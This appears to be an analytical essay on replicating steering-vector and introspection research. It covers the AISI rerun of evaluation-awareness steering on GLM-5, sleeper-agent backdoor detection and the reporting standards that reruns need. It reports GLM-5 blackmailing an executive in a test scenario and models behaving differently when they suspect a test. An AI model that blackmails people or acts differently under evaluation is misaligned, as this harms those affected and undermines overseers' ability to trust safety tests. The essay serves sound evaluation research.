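The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AISI repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, describes the experiment. The team used Agentic Misalignment, a scenario in which a model can blackmail a company executive. It added each steering vector to all layers at once, and tested the model's mathematics and tool use to check that it still worked. The team also built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests or ethics. In one pair, a woman put a book on the bottom shelf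 in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress the model's suspicion that it was being tested. GLM-5 typically blackmailed someone when the team steered it towards "bottom shelf", but when they steered it towards "top shelf", it often wrote that it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone. The effects didn't grow steadily with steering strength. Smith gives no percentages, so "about as much" could cover a fairly wide range.

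One explanation is that almost any large steering vector disrupts a model's decision in this scenario. Another is that the bookshelf vector overlaps by chance with the vector for suspecting a test. The second would fit the remarks about being in a test, and would be less damaging to Anthropic's method, since both vectors would then work by changing how strongly the model suspects a test. An evaluator could check for this by removing the part of the bookshelf vector that points along the suspicion vector and running the test again. If the effect disappears, the overlap caused it.

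Anthropic's best reply is that its own controls behaved differently. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of Anthropic's system cards, which reports that random controls had "substantially smaller effects" than the intended vector. This matters because the card covers Claude, which the AISI experiment did not test.

But both results may be right if Anthropic's controls were random directions, which we would expect to have less effect than the bookshelf vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length, so little of the vector lies along the directions the model uses. A vector built from two real sentences lies among those directions, even if the sentences are about furniture.

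A single control vector is also too few. It is better to build many and count those whose effect is at least as large as the intended vector's. With 19 control vectors, a useless vector has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. If 6 of the 19 do at least as well as the intended vector, a useless vector would have a 7 in 20 chance of ranking that high, so the result is weak evidence that the effect is specific to the intended vector.

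*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* provides better support for the general method. The researchers trained a model to use type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. They therefore knew what the model would do in real use, and steering made it behave that way during a test. This shows that such a vector can work, at least on a harmless habit trained into the model. The result doesn't show what else the vector would change in a blackmail scenario.

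The AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in use. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic now has to show that its vector has more effect than vectors from unrelated sentences. Only Anthropic can run this comparison on Claude. It already has the software and the scenario, so trying 50 such vectors shouldn't take much extra work.

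A rerun can also fail because it tests a different claim. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, followed up an Anthropic post about detecting "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on). In November 2026 the researchers built a direction from six questions in that post and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 open models. It worked no better than random directions. Anthropic's post was about detection, though, so its result could hold even if steering along the same direction does nothing. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

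Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. An evaluator who repeats a steering result should therefore read some of the text the steered model writes, even if the original test used only multiple-choice questions.

### Whether models notice an injected concept

If a model could report accurately on its own hidden states, a developer might offer those reports as explanations, with no need for a list of named concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested a basic version of this ability. He added a steering vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something, named the right concept, did so before its own words could have given the concept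 away, and stayed coherent.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context, and warned that models may make up many of the further details in their reports.

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, perhaps the closest match for a large Claude model that outsiders could download. The researcher ran 400 trials, 20 for each combination of two concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five injection strengths and two ways of setting up the conversation. None succeeded. In 80 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to notice one. At low strengths the concept didn't appear in the answer, and at high strengths the model named it but wrote nonsense. Trying other layers and smaller steps in strength didn't help.

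The result is fairly clear for these two concepts, because if the true success rate at some setting were 20%, 20 trials would all fail only about 1% of the time. But it is weak evidence about other concepts. If one concept in five worked nearly every time in Llama and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be about 20%, but two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials each was given. A test would need 14 concepts to bring the chance that they all fail below 5%. The researcher also had to run the model with less precise numbers to fit it on rented hardware, which may have changed the model's behavior.

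In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller open model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, normally denied that anything had been injected, even though its late layers carried a clear signal of the injection. The signal faded sharply just before the output. After the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. They measured shifts in the model's output probabilities, which is a more lenient test than Lindsey's, so the figure isn't comparable with his 20%. The result still means that a model's denial isn't good evidence that it has no such signal.

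A model that correctly reports an injection may not be introspecting. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, so a test that only asks "Did you detect an injection?" may measure that tendency. Lindsey's stricter criteria guard against this, because a model that merely says yes more often wouldn't name the right concept.

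Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models couldn't reliably distinguish an edit to their hidden states from an unusual change to the input. The models may therefore detect that something is odd without identifying its source. Other experiments on large open models are consistent with this. The models often detect an injection but, when asked what was injected, name a common, concrete thing such as an apple.

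On 4 December 2026, Eleos AI published the broadest rerun so far, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026). Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how far other factors could explain the results, including some models' tendency to deny having mental states. He calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that these factors account for much of the apparent introspection.

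Anthropic can reply that it only claimed an unreliable ability in particular Claude models, and that differences in training after the initial phase may explain why Llama lacks it. These experiments don't rule that out. But Shiller argues that because open models show similar effects for other reasons, researchers with special access must now show that their own models are different. This seems right, and Anthropic could, for example, test whether Claude can distinguish an injected concept from a strange sentence in the prompt.

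### Three methods on up to 36 models

A method can also fail to generalise even when its developers hide nothing and test open models. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues took three published methods that had originally been tested on a handful of models and reran them on up to 36, from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares a late layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. Function vectors come from parts of the model that carry information about a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers average the output of these parts over many examples and add the average to the hidden state on a new prompt. Task vectors are similar, but researchers record a hidden state after a few examples and use it to replace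 one on the new prompt.

All three turned out to vary greatly between models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Models in the same family share much of their training data and design, so 36 models provide less evidence than 36 unrelated ones would. The 36 models come from 14 families, or about 2.6 per family. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.8, and the 36 models provide about as much evidence as 20 unrelated ones. That is still far more than most steering papers test.

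The developers of these methods reported what they found on the models they had, and those results may well stand. They could argue that each new model might need its own tuning. That is harder to accept from someone who sells a method as general, because tuning is then part of using the method, and buyers need to know how often it succeeds. Anyone who claims that one of these methods works on a new model now has to test it on that model.

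A developer that makes claims only about its own model doesn't need to show that they hold for other models. Guide Labs, for instance, could be right about Steerling-8B even if no other concept bottleneck model worked.

### What others need to repeat a test

Many of the disagreements above can't be settled because somebody left out a detail. The Eiffel Tower researcher had to guess the layer, since Anthropic had revealed only that its bridge feature came from the middle of the model. Each missing item spoils a different comparison:

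| Item | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, including numerical precision | A different result may come from a different checkpoint or from rounding |
| Steering vectors and the texts behind them | Nobody can tell a bad method from a badly built vector |
| Layer and token positions | A failure may only mean that the edit was in the wrong place |
| Strength, with the length of the vector | Others may push much harder or more gently than the developer did |
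| Prompts, including system prompts | A change in wording can look like a difference between models |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Nobody can separate the effect of steering from chance |
| Judge model, its version and its instructions | A more lenient judge can look like better steering |
| Raw outputs, with a rating for each | Readers can't check the judge or combine the ratings differently |
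| Failed runs and discarded settings | The best of 30 attempts looks like a typical one |
| Analysis plan, dated before the test | Nobody can tell whether the measure of success came after the results |

The strength of a steering vector is hard to interpret unless the vector's length is also reported. A strength of 8 with a vector of length 1 gives the same push as a strength of 2 with a vector of length 4. The relative size of a push also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the typical length of a hidden state roughly equals its layer number, so a push of length 8 is about half the length of the hidden state in layer 15 but less than a third in layer 27. A developer should report the push as a share of the typical hidden state's length, as well as the raw number.

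The effect of steering strength can also depend on whether people use the model in ordinary chats or inside AI agents. Researchers steered six models in both settings and found that the same vector could have a larger effect in agents than in chats at one strength and a smaller effect at another. A developer who published results at only one strength could therefore truthfully report that steering works better in agents or that it works worse.

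With the raw outputs, readers can check a score without running the model and see whether it changes when the ratings are combined in a different order. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the reported score of 0.44 comes from taking the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averaging across answers. Averaging each rating across answers first (1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency) and then taking the harmonic mean gives 1.00.

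The same random seed can produce different text on different hardware, which limits how much seeds help in repeating a result. The developer should still publish them, and should also run each test several times and report how much the results vary. An outsider can then check whether a new result falls within the normal range.

Failed runs matter most when the headline figure comes from the best setting. Lindsey's 20% success rate is for the best layer and strength, so anyone who reruns the test at one slightly different setting should expect a lower rate. The developer should publish the success rate at every setting it tried.

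Developers of closed models won't publish their weights, and outsiders can't use vectors for a model whose hidden states they can't edit. The developers can still publish the texts used to build the vectors, the prompts, the outputs and the code. They can also run their method on one open-weight model and release everything from that run. Outsiders would first repeat that run exactly. If they got the same numbers, an error in their setup would be an unlikely explanation for a later failure on a third model.

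Anthropic has come close to this with its natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions as well as the code, so outsiders can train their own version and compare it with the developer's. Anthropic could make the same kind of comparison possible for the steering vectors meant to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. To do so, it could publish its own results on GLM-5 with the original vectors and with the bookshelf.
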